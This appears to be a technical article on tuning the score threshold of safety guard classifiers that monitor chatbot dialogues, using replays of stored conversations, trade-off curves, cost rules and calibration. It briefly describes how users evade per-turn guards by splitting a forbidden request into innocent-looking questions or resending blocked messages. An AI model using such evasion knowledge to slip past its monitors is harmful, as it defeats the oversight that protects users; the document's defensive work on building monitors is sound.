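# Choosing a guard threshold by replaying logged dialogues

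## What a guard threshold is and how stored dialogues are replayed

A guard is a classifier that scores the turns, or individual messages, in a dialogue between a user and an AI assistant. A high score triggers an action, usually a block. Companies run guards alongside their assistants because users can still get a well-trained language model to give harmful answers. The guard is often a second, smaller language model. Engineers also call it a guardrail, a safeguard or a monitor.

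The threshold is the score, from 0 to 1, at or above which the guard acts. Lowering it blocks more harmful turns but also more harmless ones. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards in Southeast Asian languages, the common practice is to leave the threshold at 0.5. But two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, did best at about 0.1 on a measure that combines how much harm a guard catches with how often its blocks are right.

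A team can look for a better threshold than the default by replaying its stored dialogues, which means applying a new guard setting to them without running them again. The team takes last month's conversations, finds which turns each candidate threshold would have blocked, and compares the harm stopped with the legitimate turns lost. Replay takes few resources, and the team can test settings without exposing users to bad ones. How well the counts predict live behaviour depends on what happens after a block, which the stored dialogue may not show.

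### What a guard scores and what it does

Some guards score the user's turn before the assistant answers, and others score the assistant's turn before the user reads it. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained one model to do both. Its input contains the conversation so far and an instruction that names the side to judge. They kept the two tasks separate because users mostly ask for information while assistants supply it, so the signs of harm differ.

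A guard can also act in the middle of a turn. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, describes a guard that rescores a streaming answer at the end of every sentence and stops the answer once the probability of harm reaches the threshold. *ProbGuard* (2026) defines its score as the probability that an unfinished answer will turn out unsafe if continued. It estimates that probability by sampling many continuations and calculating the share that a judge marks unsafe.

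A guard that scores turns one at a time can miss a user who splits a forbidden procedure into a series of innocent questions, each of which scores low. The guard in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) is designed to catch this. It keeps a running score for the whole history, based on how far the topic has drifted, how much sensitive information the assistant has disclosed, and whether the assistant's refusals are becoming rarer. This score can cross the threshold at turn 12 even if no single turn would have. Both kinds of guard can be replayed in much the same way, as long as they produce one number per turn.

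What the guard does at the threshold matters much more. A stopping guard ends the dialogue when it blocks, while a retry guard refuses one step and lets the dialogue continue. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses both kinds for AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, and the distinction also applies to chat. A guard can also take a milder action, such as issuing a warning, adding a note to an audit log, or handing the request to another model with stricter rules. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla prompts, refuses a prompt when the unsafe score is at least 0.43, sends it for review when the uncertainty is at least 0.45, and otherwise lets it through. Anyone replaying dialogues through this guard must either vary both thresholds or hold one fixed.

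### Where the score comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a number, the logit, for every token it could write next, and a higher logit means a likelier token. Llama Guard's training makes the first token of its output either "safe" or "unsafe", so the verdict is already present in two logits before the model has written anything. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, turn them into a score like this:

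$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Here $z$ is the logit of each word, and the guard acts if $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is at or above the threshold. This score depends only on the difference between the two logits. It is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.9 when the logit for "unsafe" is higher by about 2.2, and 0.3 when it is lower by about 0.85. A guard that prints the more likely of the two words therefore has a default threshold of 0.5.

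Other methods give slightly different scores. *Granite Guardian* (2024) has the model answer "Yes" or "No" to whether there is a risk, then adds up the probabilities of each word's spellings, such as "yes" and "YES", among the likeliest tokens. In *TWGuard*, a guard for Taiwanese usage, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) take the probability of the word the model wrote and subtract it from 1 if that word was "safe". Suppose a model gives "safe" a probability of 0.6, "unsafe" 0.3, and other tokens the remaining 0.1. Wang and Li's formula yields 0.33 and *TWGuard*'s yields 0.40, so a threshold of 0.35 would block the turn only under *TWGuard*'s method.

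You can't test different thresholds on a guard that returns only a label, because someone else has already chosen the threshold. Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with other moderation tools, using a main metric that needs scores at many thresholds. They could not compute it for GPT-4 or Microsoft's Azure service, because neither returned a probability. Azure did return a whole number from 0 to 6, which allowed six cut-offs.

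Wang and Li make the same complaint about Qwen3Guard, a rival guard that writes its verdict as text and sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), but there is no setting in between. In Chu and colleagues' test, strict mode roughly tripled the share of harmless prompts blocked. The complaint seems a little overstated for anyone who has the model's weights. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) feed a model the opening of its own answer template and read the logits where the label would come next. This method should also work on a guard whose label is not its first token, but a customer whose supplier returns only the text can't use it.

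A continuous score can be nearly useless for tuning a threshold if almost all its values sit near the ends of the scale. Chegini and colleagues compared a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that gave its verdict immediately with one that first wrote out its reasoning. After reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including the wrong ones. The score for one harmless message rose from 9% unsafe to 99% during the reasoning. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe content without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Asking models to state their confidence in words worked even worse, and at the same limit it caught no unsafe content on several data sets.

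### The replay

The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the log and the labels. Choose the dialogues, mark every turn harmful or legitimate under a written policy, and leave both alone from then on.
2. Score every turn once, with one version of the guard, giving it the same context that it would have had live.
3. Apply each candidate threshold to the stored scores. A turn counts as blocked if its score is at or above the threshold.
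4. Count the outcomes: harmful turns blocked and passed, legitimate turns blocked and passed.

Nearly all the work is in the first two steps, labelling and scoring, and the team does it once. A thousand turns need a thousand labels and a thousand guard calls whether the team tries four thresholds or four hundred, since the rest is comparing stored numbers. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a rerun instead. Engineers wrote 215 interactions, each with the response they expected, and ran all of them through four configurations of a chatbot, from no guards to three. Detected policy violations rose from 75% to about 99%. Because the chatbot produces new answers under every configuration, a rerun shows how the whole system behaves on prepared questions, but each setting needs a complete new run. A replay keeps the stored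 answers and changes only the decision to block them.

In step 3, the treatment of scores equal to the threshold depends on the guard. Wang and Li's guard acts at or above the threshold, while the gate in Zhao and colleagues acts only above it. The difference hardly matters when scores are finely graded. But with a threshold of 4 on a whole-number scale like Azure's, the first rule blocks every turn scored 4 and the second blocks none of them.

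For all this the log needs seven fields per turn:

- the text of the turn
- the context that the guard saw, meaning earlier turns and any system instructions
- the guard's version
- its score
- the action taken
- the label
- the time

The version field matters because scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Mishra and colleagues' guard can record similar fields for later audit: a timestamp, a session identifier, the policy version and the scores.

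A log doesn't need to store the guard's scores if rerunning the guard reproduces them, as it did for all 3,589 scores that Zhao and colleagues recomputed from one log. They also found no use for recorded gate decisions, since applying a known rule to known scores gives the same decisions. A chat service should probably still keep the action field, because it shows where an earlier guard cut a dialogue short, leaving no later turns to score in a replay.

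The label is the field that takes the most work to collect, and it must apply to a specific turn, because a label for the whole dialogue is much weaker evidence. In a made-up episode from Zhao and colleagues, four steps score 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a stopping gate set at 0.94 ends the episode at the third. This is too late to prevent harm at the second step but prevents harm at the fourth. A log that records only "harm occurred" doesn't show which case applies. On 300 real test episodes, logs with harm marked step by step let them certify that a stopping gate would leave at most 6.4% of episodes harmful. Without those marks, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%.

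Labelling everything by hand usually costs too much, and the shortcuts can introduce errors. For one part of their data, Chu and colleagues used two automated tools to pick 930 of 21,012 distinct prompts for human annotators. They took their legitimate examples from prompts that the tools had scored low. A harmful prompt that both tools missed would therefore be labelled legitimate, and a guard that caught it would be counted as making a false block.

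### An example log

The following log is invented, and later sections return to it. It holds 200 dialogues with 1,000 turns, of which 40 are harmful and 960 legitimate. The guard scored every turn while the log was running and blocked none, so each dialogue ran to its natural end. Replaying it at four thresholds gives these counts:

| Threshold | Harmful turns blocked (of 40) | Legitimate turns blocked (of 960) | Recall | False-block rate | Precision |
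|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38 | 96 | 95% | 10.0% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 34 | 38 | 85% | 4.0% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 28 | 10 | 70% | 1.0% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 1 | 40% | 0.1% | 94% |

Recall is the share of harmful turns that the guard blocks. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocks 34 of 40. The false-block rate, which most papers call the false positive rate, is the share of legitimate turns that the guard blocks, which is 38 of 960 at the same threshold. Precision is the share of blocked turns that are harmful. At 0.5 the guard blocks 72 turns, of which 34 are harmful, so slightly more than half of its blocks are mistakes even though it allows 96% of legitimate turns.

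That looks odd until one considers prevalence, the share of all turns that are harmful. In this log it is 4%. Legitimate turns outnumber harmful ones by 24 to 1, and a small error rate on a large group produces many errors. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-block rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For this reason, published precision figures don't carry over well to data with a different prevalence of unsafe prompts. Chu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on a set in which 20% of prompts were unsafe and measured a recall of 56.4%, a false-block rate of 2.6% and a precision of 84.3%. They drew that set from a larger pool in which 7.18% were unsafe. With the same recall and false-block rate, the formula gives a precision of about 63% at the pool's prevalence and about 47% at the example log's 4%.

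Precision also makes a guard that rarely acts look better than it is, which is why *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, requires it to be read together with recall. In the bottom row of the table, at a threshold of 0.9, nearly every block is right, but the guard lets through 24 of the 40 harmful turns. Which row a team should prefer depends on how serious each kind of error is for that team.

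### Counting turns and stopping dialogues

The numbers in the table count each turn separately, but a guard that stops a dialogue also prevents the turns that would have followed. In another invented dialogue, a user asks how to clean a mouldy bathroom (score 0.10), and the assistant warns against mixing two cleaning products (0.62). The user asks why (0.35). The assistant's reply, the only harmful turn, goes on to explain how to make the toxic gas on purpose (0.91).

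At a threshold of 0.5, counting the replay by turns gives one false block, at turn 2, and one correct block, at turn 4. A guard that stops the dialogue when it blocks would have ended this one at turn 2, so the correct block at turn 4 would never have happened. It would have prevented the harmful reply, but only by mistakenly blocking a sensible safety warning, which would also have cut off the user's legitimate question at turn 3. Counting by dialogues would score this as a harmful dialogue successfully stopped, even though, counted by turns, the guard's only action was an error. A report that gives "recall" without saying whether it counts turns or dialogues is therefore ambiguous.

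Replaying a stopping guard means reading each dialogue from the start, cutting it at the first score that reaches the threshold, and ignoring the rest. Here, any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.62 cuts at turn 2. A threshold above 0.62 and up to 0.91 keeps turn 3 and cuts at turn 4, which is the correct place. No threshold cuts at turn 3, because turn 2 scored higher. Zhao and colleagues call a step that scores higher than every step before it a running maximum, and a stopping guard can end a dialogue only at such a step.

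Stopping also makes false blocks more harmful than the rate per turn suggests. The average dialogue in the example log has five turns. If a legitimate dialogue of that length faced a false-block rate of 4.0% per turn, and the guard's mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false block would be $1 - (1 - 0.04)^5$, or about 18%. At the threshold of 0.3, where the rate per turn is 10%, it would be 41%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, since someone writing a crime novel will set off the same false alarm repeatedly, so fewer dialogues would be affected than these figures imply. At the threshold of 0.5, the log's 38 false blocks can fall in at most 38 of the 200 dialogues, or 19%.

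## Reading a trade-off curve and choosing a point on it

A trade-off curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-block rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. Most papers call it an ROC curve, short for "receiver operating characteristic". The example log gives four points: (0.1%, 40%) at a threshold of 0.9, (1.0%, 70%) at 0.7, (4.0%, 85%) at 0.5 and (10.0%, 95%) at 0.3. A guard that never blocks sits at (0%, 0%), and one that blocks everything sits at (100%, 100%). Straight lines join neighbouring points. With random scores, the curve would follow the diagonal from (0%, 0%) to (100%, 100%). The closer the curve comes to the top left corner, the better the guard.

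Four thresholds make a coarse curve. To draw a finer one, a program sorts all 1,000 turns by score and works down the list, moving up by 1/40 for each harmful turn and right by 1/960 for each legitimate one. Provost and Fawcett say in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that the program should count all turns with the same score before it plots the next point. Otherwise the order of the tied turns makes the guard look better or worse than it is. This matters most for whole-number scores like Azure's.

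### The area under the curve

Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful turn scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example log gives 0.96.

Nearly all of the 0.96 area under the curve comes from settings nobody would use. The stretch where the guard blocks more than 10% of legitimate turns contributes 0.88. The stretch below a false-block rate of 1% can contribute at most 0.01, because it covers only 1% of the curve's width. Suppose the ten highest scores in the log all belonged to legitimate turns, and the rest of the curve stayed the same. A team that could tolerate false blocks on at most 1% of legitimate turns would then catch no harm, down from at least 40%, but the area would fall only from 0.960 to 0.954.

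Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, give an example where choosing the classifier with the larger area under the ROC curve would be wrong. Their data had 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones. The first classifier had an area of 0.813 and the second 0.875, but the first ranked more than half of the positives near the top. The areas under the precision-recall curves were 0.514 for the first and 0.038 for the second.

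Comparing two guards by area also judges them under different assumptions about how bad a miss is, and the team chose neither set of assumptions. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, building on a 2009 result by Hand. If the scores are true probabilities, the area averages the harm from mistakes over many possible values for how bad a miss is, and the classifier's own scores determine the weight each value gets.

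### The precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve shows the region with few false blocks more clearly than the ROC curve does. In the example log, precision falls from 94% at 40% recall to 28% at 95% recall. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces precision by 20 points but moves the ROC curve right by less than one percentage point, which is hard to see on a full-size plot.

Both curves contain the same counts. Davis and Goadrich prove that, on a fixed data set, if one guard's curve lies above another's everywhere in one plot, it also does in the other. But straight lines between points on the precision-recall plot give the wrong precision. Halfway between the points for thresholds 0.7 and 0.5, the guard would catch 31 harmful turns and block 24 legitimate ones, which is a precision of 56%, but a straight line gives 60%. The error can be far larger. For one curve with badly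 spaced points, Davis and Goadrich calculated an area of 0.50 with straight lines and 0.031 with correct interpolation.

*Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space* (2012) points out that the precision-recall curve also moves when prevalence changes, even if the ROC curve stays the same. At any given recall, there is a minimum precision that even the worst guard can't fall below. In the example log, the minimum at 70% recall is 2.8%, which is the precision when the guard blocks all 960 legitimate turns. The unreachable part of the plot below this minimum grows with prevalence, so areas under the precision-recall curve aren't comparable between data sets with different prevalences.

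### Dominated points and the convex hull

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both recall and false blocks and better on at least one of them. Suppose the team also replays the dialogues through a second guard, at a setting that catches 65% of harmful turns and blocks 3% of legitimate ones. The first guard at 0.7 catches more harmful turns and blocks fewer legitimate ones, so the team can discard the second guard's setting regardless of how it weighs recall against false blocks.

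Some thresholds are never the best choice, even though no other threshold dominates them. Suppose a threshold of 0.6 would have blocked 30 harmful turns and 28 legitimate ones. It catches more than 0.7 and makes fewer false blocks than 0.5, so neither dominates it. But a guard that used 0.5 on a random 64% of turns and 0.7 on the rest would, on average, make the same 28 false blocks and catch almost 32 harmful turns. The convex hull is the line a string would follow if stretched over the top of all the points, from (0%, 0%) to (100%, 100%), and 0.6 lies below it. Provost and Fawcett prove that, however the two errors are weighted and however common harm is, some corner of the hull has the lowest expected loss. All four thresholds in the example log are corners.

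Few teams would want to run the random mixture, because two users who sent the same message could be treated differently, and a user whose message the guard blocked could resend it, hoping for the laxer setting. The hull is mainly useful for pruning the list of candidates.

### Four rules that choose four different thresholds

The curve doesn't say which point to use. Four common rules, applied to the same four rows of the log, disagree completely.

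| Threshold | Recall | False-block rate | Youden's index | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 10.00% | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 3.96% | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 1.04% | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.10% | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Youden's index is recall minus the false-block rate, and the rule is to choose the threshold where the index is highest, which is 0.3. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) used this rule to set what they call the optimal threshold for three guards they had trained to detect toxic text. The threshold is optimal only if a percentage point of recall is worth the same as a percentage point of false blocks. In the example log, the first is 0.4 of a turn and the second is 9.6 turns, so following the rule means accepting up to 24 false blocks to catch one more harmful turn. That might be reasonable, but 24 is just the ratio of legitimate to harmful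 turns in the log.

A recall floor selects the highest threshold that still catches a required share of harm. With a floor of 80%, that threshold is 0.5. This method gives no credit for catching more than the required share. Kezins and colleagues also tried an extreme version, a "pessimistic" threshold low enough to catch every harmful example in their evaluation data. None of the four thresholds in the log does that, since two harmful turns scored below 0.3. A single harmful turn with an unusually low score can lower such a threshold for everybody.

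F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In counts it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of harmful turns blocked, $FP$ the number of legitimate turns blocked and $FN$ the number of harmful turns missed. It is highest at 0.7. Legitimate turns that the guard correctly lets through don't appear in the formula, so F1 gives no credit for them. Its exchange rate is also odd. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, show that the best-F1 rule blocks a case when the odds that it is positive are at least $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$, measured at the best threshold. In the log that is 28/50, or 0.56, so the rule accepts about 1.8 false blocks to catch one more harmful turn. A worse guard has a lower ratio and so accepts more. With a guard that can't tell harmful from legitimate at all, the rule blocks everything.

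F1 also depends heavily on prevalence. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's test of its own detector of attacks on language models, used data in which most samples were attacks. Blocking everything would have given an F1 of 84% on that data, compared with under 8% on the example log. Goehausen and Sousa also chose the best-F1 threshold on five different splits of the data. The thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. These results suggest that F1 was nearly flat over almost half the scale and so could not determine where to set the threshold, although Goehausen and Sousa take them as a sign of stability.

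The capped-rate rule, known in statistics as the Neyman-Pearson criterion, selects the threshold with the highest recall among those whose false-block rate is within a limit. Any rate within the limit is equally acceptable, and no gain in recall justifies exceeding it. In this log, a 1% limit works out to 9.6 false blocks, so at most nine are allowed. A threshold of 0.7 produces ten, so the rule selects 0.9, and recall drops from 70% to 40% because of one turn. Much of that loss comes from trying only four thresholds. A threshold slightly above 0.7 might well avoid the tenth false block and keep most of the recall. A difference of one false block is also well within the sampling error of the plotted points.

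### Pricing both errors

The cost rule has the team state the exchange rate directly. Let $c_m$ be the cost of a miss and $c_f$ the cost of a false block. With prevalence $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-block rate $f$, the average cost per turn is

$$C = \pi(1-r)\,c_m + (1-\pi)f\,c_f$$

Lowering the threshold raises recall by some amount $\Delta r$ and the false-block rate by $\Delta f$. The extra harm caught saves $\pi\,\Delta r\,c_m$ and the extra false blocks cost $(1-\pi)\,\Delta f\,c_f$. The change is worth making as long as

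$$\frac{\Delta r}{\Delta f} > \frac{c_f}{c_m}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The left side is the slope of the curve. On the convex hull, the slope decreases from left to right, so the team should keep lowering the threshold until the slope falls to the value on the right side.

Suppose a miss is as bad as ten false blocks. At the log's prevalence of 4%, the right side of the rule is 1/10 × 24, or 2.4. The slope is 384 from the origin to the point for threshold 0.9, then 32 to 0.7, 5.1 to 0.5 and 1.7 to 0.3. It drops below 2.4 after 0.5, so the rule gives a threshold of 0.5. Adding up the errors in the log, with each miss counted as ten false blocks, gives the same answer. The total is 116 at 0.3, 98 at 0.5, 130 at 0.7 and 241 at 0.9, compared with 400 with no guard.

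You can often choose a threshold without knowing exactly how many false blocks are as bad as one miss. Here, 0.5 is the right choice if a miss is as bad as anywhere from 4.7 to 14.5 false blocks, so it doesn't matter whether the true figure is eight or ten. Provost and Fawcett routinely check whether the choice holds across the plausible range. In one of their examples, a false alarm costs \$10 to \$20 and a miss \$200 to \$250, and the same classifier is best throughout. In another, with a wider range, three classifiers are each best for part of it, so the team needs to think more about the costs.

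Flores and colleagues describe a related tool from medicine called decision curve analysis. It plots net benefit against how many false alarms count as much as one miss. Net benefit is the number of harmful cases caught, minus the number of false alarms divided by that ratio. If ten false blocks count as much as one miss, a threshold of 0.5 has a net benefit of 34 − 3.8, or about 30 harmful turns per 1,000. Using no guard has a net benefit of zero, so the plot also shows when a guard does more harm than good.

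### Correcting for prevalence

A team often includes a higher share of harmful dialogues in its log than it sees in live traffic, because otherwise it would have very few to count. Chu and colleagues enriched their test set in this way. The ROC curve stays the same, provided that the harmful and legitimate turns in the log each resemble their live counterparts. Enrichment makes precision and the cost rule wrong for live traffic, but the team can correct both by putting the live prevalence into the formulas.

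Suppose one live turn in 1,000 is harmful. Then out of 100,000 turns, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are legitimate. At a threshold of 0.7, the guard catches 70 of the harmful turns and blocks about 1,040 legitimate ones. Its precision is about 6%, compared with 74% in the log.

With a miss still counted as ten false blocks, the required slope rises from 2.4 to 99.9. Only the part of the curve up to 0.9 is that steep, so 0.9 is now the best threshold. Per 100,000 turns, the errors are equivalent to about 700 false blocks at 0.9 and 1,340 at 0.7, compared with 1,000 with no guard. At this weighting and prevalence, 0.7 is worse than no guard, even though it has the best F1 in the log.

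The next table gives the range of prices, in false blocks per miss, at which each threshold is the cheapest of the four.

| Threshold | Prevalence 4% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.5 to 432 | 604 to about 18,000 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 to 14.5 | 194 to 604 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 to 4.7 | 31 to 194 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 to 0.75 | 2.6 to 31 |

The table also shows how the other rules implicitly weigh missed harmful turns against false blocks. At a prevalence of 4%, a team that caps false blocks at 1% and so chooses a threshold of 0.9 is acting as if a miss mattered less than a false block. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same choice makes sense if a miss is 3 to 31 times as bad as a false block.

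Hu (2026) applied a cost formula of this kind to whole models in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for content moderators, using each model's built-in cut-off. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost when both errors counted equally. When 5% or less of the content was harmful, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest cost, because it flagged only 10% of harmless items, though it missed 54% of harmful ones. Hu's comparison leaves out the option of using no moderator. At a prevalence of 1%, with both errors counted equally, OLMo's error rates give a cost of about 0.10 per item, compared with 0.01 for flagging nothing.

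### From turns to dialogues

Even a low limit on false blocks per turn can let the guard wrongly block a turn in many legitimate dialogues. At the log's threshold of 0.7, the guard blocks 1.04% of legitimate turns. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false block in a legitimate 20-turn dialogue would be $1-(1-0.0104)^{20}$, or about 19%. Under the same assumption, keeping that chance down to 1% would require blocking only about 0.05% of legitimate turns, which is half the rate at the 0.9 threshold.

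Real mistakes cluster, though. In the most extreme case, where the guard blocks either every turn of a legitimate dialogue or none, only about 1% of legitimate 20-turn dialogues would be affected. The true figure is probably between 1% and 19%, and we can't narrow it down from the per-turn rate alone.

The team should count dialogues directly. For each dialogue with no harmful turn, it takes the highest score of any turn. The guard blocks somewhere in that dialogue exactly when this score reaches the threshold, so the false-block rate per dialogue is the share of these dialogues whose highest score is at or above the threshold. Goehausen and Sousa do the same within a single prompt, giving a long prompt the score of its highest-scoring piece. Long dialogues have more turns that could be wrongly blocked, so the team should report their rate separately from the rate for short ones. An average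 over a log full of three-turn exchanges is a poor guide to the rate for people who use the assistant for an hour.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Scores are calibrated if they match the actual frequency of harm, so that 80% of the turns that score 0.8 are harmful. With calibrated scores, you can apply the cost rule without a trade-off curve. Flores and colleagues give the standard result that the best threshold is $c_f/(c_f+c_m)$, where $c_f$ is the weight given to a false block and $c_m$ is the weight given to a miss. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false block, the best threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

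A count by score band shows that the example log's scores are far from calibrated. The last column adjusts the shares to a prevalence of 0.1%.

| Score | Turns | Harmful | Share harmful | Share at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 17 | 16 | 94% | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 21 | 12 | 57% | 3% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 34 | 6 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 62 | 4 | 6% | 0.2% |
| below 0.3 | 866 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.006% |

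In the log, 18% of turns that score between 0.5 and 0.7 are harmful. Blocking every score band in which more than 9% of turns are harmful gives a threshold of 0.5 in the log and 0.9 at the lower prevalence, as the slopes did. A replay finds the right threshold whether or not the scores are calibrated, as long as the prevalence is right. However, a threshold carried over from another guard or another stream of traffic may be wrong.

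The same mismatch explains why the example log appears to conflict with a result from Lipton and colleagues. They prove that when scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so it can never be above 0.5. The example log's best F1 is 0.72, at a threshold of 0.7. If its scores were calibrated, the best threshold would be about 0.36.

Recent tests find that real guards are also miscalibrated, some badly. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups a model's verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Hu tested six general-purpose models and four dedicated guards on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The general-purpose models were all overconfident, with errors from 0.13 to 0.37. The guards did better, but their error still averaged 0.13 (13 percentage points) on benchmarks that don't overlap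 with their known training data. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report 0.0875 for their own guard and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. *ProbGuard*, whose score is designed to be a probability, reports 0.025 for one model on one data set. The 0.0875 and 0.025 figures come from the guards' own developers.

A guard can rank turns well and still perform poorly at a threshold of 0.5. On one set of harmful and harmless answers, Lek and colleagues measured an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91 for ShieldGemma 2B, but an F1 of only 0.26 at 0.5. The guard must have scored most of the harmful answers below 0.5. This fits the result in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that a larger ShieldGemma did best at a threshold of about 0.1. Lek and colleagues defend the fixed threshold because developers often don't know the prevalence they would need for tuning. That is fair for comparing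 default settings, but a reader who rejected the guard because of its F1 of 0.26 would miss that its ranking is usable.

The common repair for miscalibrated scores is temperature scaling, which divides the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits by a constant fitted on labelled data. The constants Hu fitted ranged from 2.7, which turns a score of 0.90 into 0.69, to 9.0, which turns it into 0.56. Scaling cut the general-purpose models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no verdicts at the 0.5 threshold, because a score of 0.5 means equal logits and stays at 0.5 whatever the constant. Llama-3.1-8B would still flag the same 85% of harmless items. The repair helps only if a team then moves its threshold to reflect how serious it considers each kind of error.

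Calibration also depends on the data used to measure it. If a score of 0.5 is exactly right on a benchmark where half the items are harmful, a turn with that score has a 0.1% chance of being harmful in traffic where one turn in 1,000 is harmful.

### A limit on false blocks or a price on both errors

Developers of guards tend to fix a false-block limit, while writers on decision theory tend to assign a penalty to each type of error. The case for the limit is largely practical. Goehausen and Sousa chose 1% because, they say, operators report that users tire of false alarms above roughly this rate and start to ignore or bypass the detector. They call the figure a deployment choice and claim no theory behind it. If such a tipping point exists, a constant penalty per false block is the wrong model, because the false block that drives users away does far more harm than the one before it.

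A limit also needs less information, because the team can check it with legitimate turns alone, which are plentiful, without knowing the prevalence or putting a number on harm to a stranger. It makes comparisons cleaner too. Goehausen and Sousa reset their own threshold to match each competitor's published false-block rate, where there was one, so that neither side gained from a laxer setting. Lek and colleagues point to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which says that for a given false-alarm rate, no test catches more unsafe text than a test that thresholds the true likelihood ratio (how much more probable the text is if it is unsafe than if it is safe). But the lemma doesn't favour a limit over the cost rule because, as Lipton and colleagues note, the cost rule also thresholds this ratio at a constant. The two methods differ only in how they set the constant.

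The argument for weighting the two kinds of error is that a limit leaves out what the team gives up to meet it. In the example log, moving from 0.7 to 0.9 to satisfy the 1% limit avoids nine false blocks but lets through twelve more harmful turns. Few people would accept that trade if they saw it stated this way. The limit also doesn't show how the trade changes with prevalence. At 0.1% prevalence, a guard that just meets the 1% limit blocks 999 legitimate turns per 100,000 to catch at most 100 harmful ones. Flores and colleagues argue that the team should examine the weights because every choice of threshold implies them anyway. They admit that the weights are rarely exact, and propose averaging the weighted error over a plausible range of them.

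The cost rule is also weak because it depends on the estimated prevalence of harmful turns as much as on the costs assigned to errors. If the team thinks 4% of turns are harmful and the truth is 0.1%, the rule picks a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.9 and makes about 38 times as many false blocks. It is easy to be that far off when the log comes from flagged or reported conversations. A threshold set by a capped rate would not change with the prevalence estimate.

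When a guard sends turns to human reviewers, the number they can handle is a third constraint, which limits the total of false and correct blocks. Provost and Fawcett show that the hull also works in this case. In the example log, if reviewers can handle 40 turns per 1,000, a threshold of 0.7 is feasible because it flags 38, but 0.5 is not because it flags 72.

A limit on the false-block rate seems the better rule when false blocks become much more harmful past a certain rate, or when the prevalence of harmful turns is unknown. Even then, the team can quickly work out how many false blocks the limit treats as equal to one missed harmful turn, as in the table of ranges for this ratio. If a 1% limit values a missed harmful turn at less than one false block, either the limit is too tight or harmful turns are far more common in the log than in the live service.

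## Causal theory: when a replay predicts a new threshold's effect

The counts used to draw a trade-off curve come from turns that users and assistants wrote while the old guard was running. If a new threshold blocks a turn that the old one allowed, the logged dialogue still continues from the allowed turn, whereas a live dialogue would continue from the block. A user who is refused may give up, reword an innocent question, or try a cleverer version of a harmful one. Whether the replay still predicts the outcome depends on what the guard does after blocking and how strict the old guard was.

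### Agree, stop or continue

Zhao and colleagues apply the old and new settings side by side to each stored dialogue until they reach a step where the two would act differently, which they call the first deviation. Before that step, a live dialogue under the new setting would unfold with the same probabilities as a stored one, because both settings have acted the same way. Every dialogue falls into one of three cases.

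- Agree: the two settings act alike at every turn, so the stored outcome is also the outcome under the new setting.
- Stop: the new setting ends the dialogue at the first deviation. No later turns take place, so the team needs to know only what happened before the stop and how to count a stopped dialogue.
- Continue: the new setting refuses one step and the dialogue goes on. The stored turns after that step followed a pass, and the log has no record of what would have followed a refusal.

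The probability that a dialogue contains harm under the new setting is the sum of three terms:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{harm}) = P_{\text{log}}(\text{harm, agree}) + E_{\text{log}}\big[\,b(h)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{stop}\}\,\big] + P_{\text{new}}(\text{harm, continue})$$

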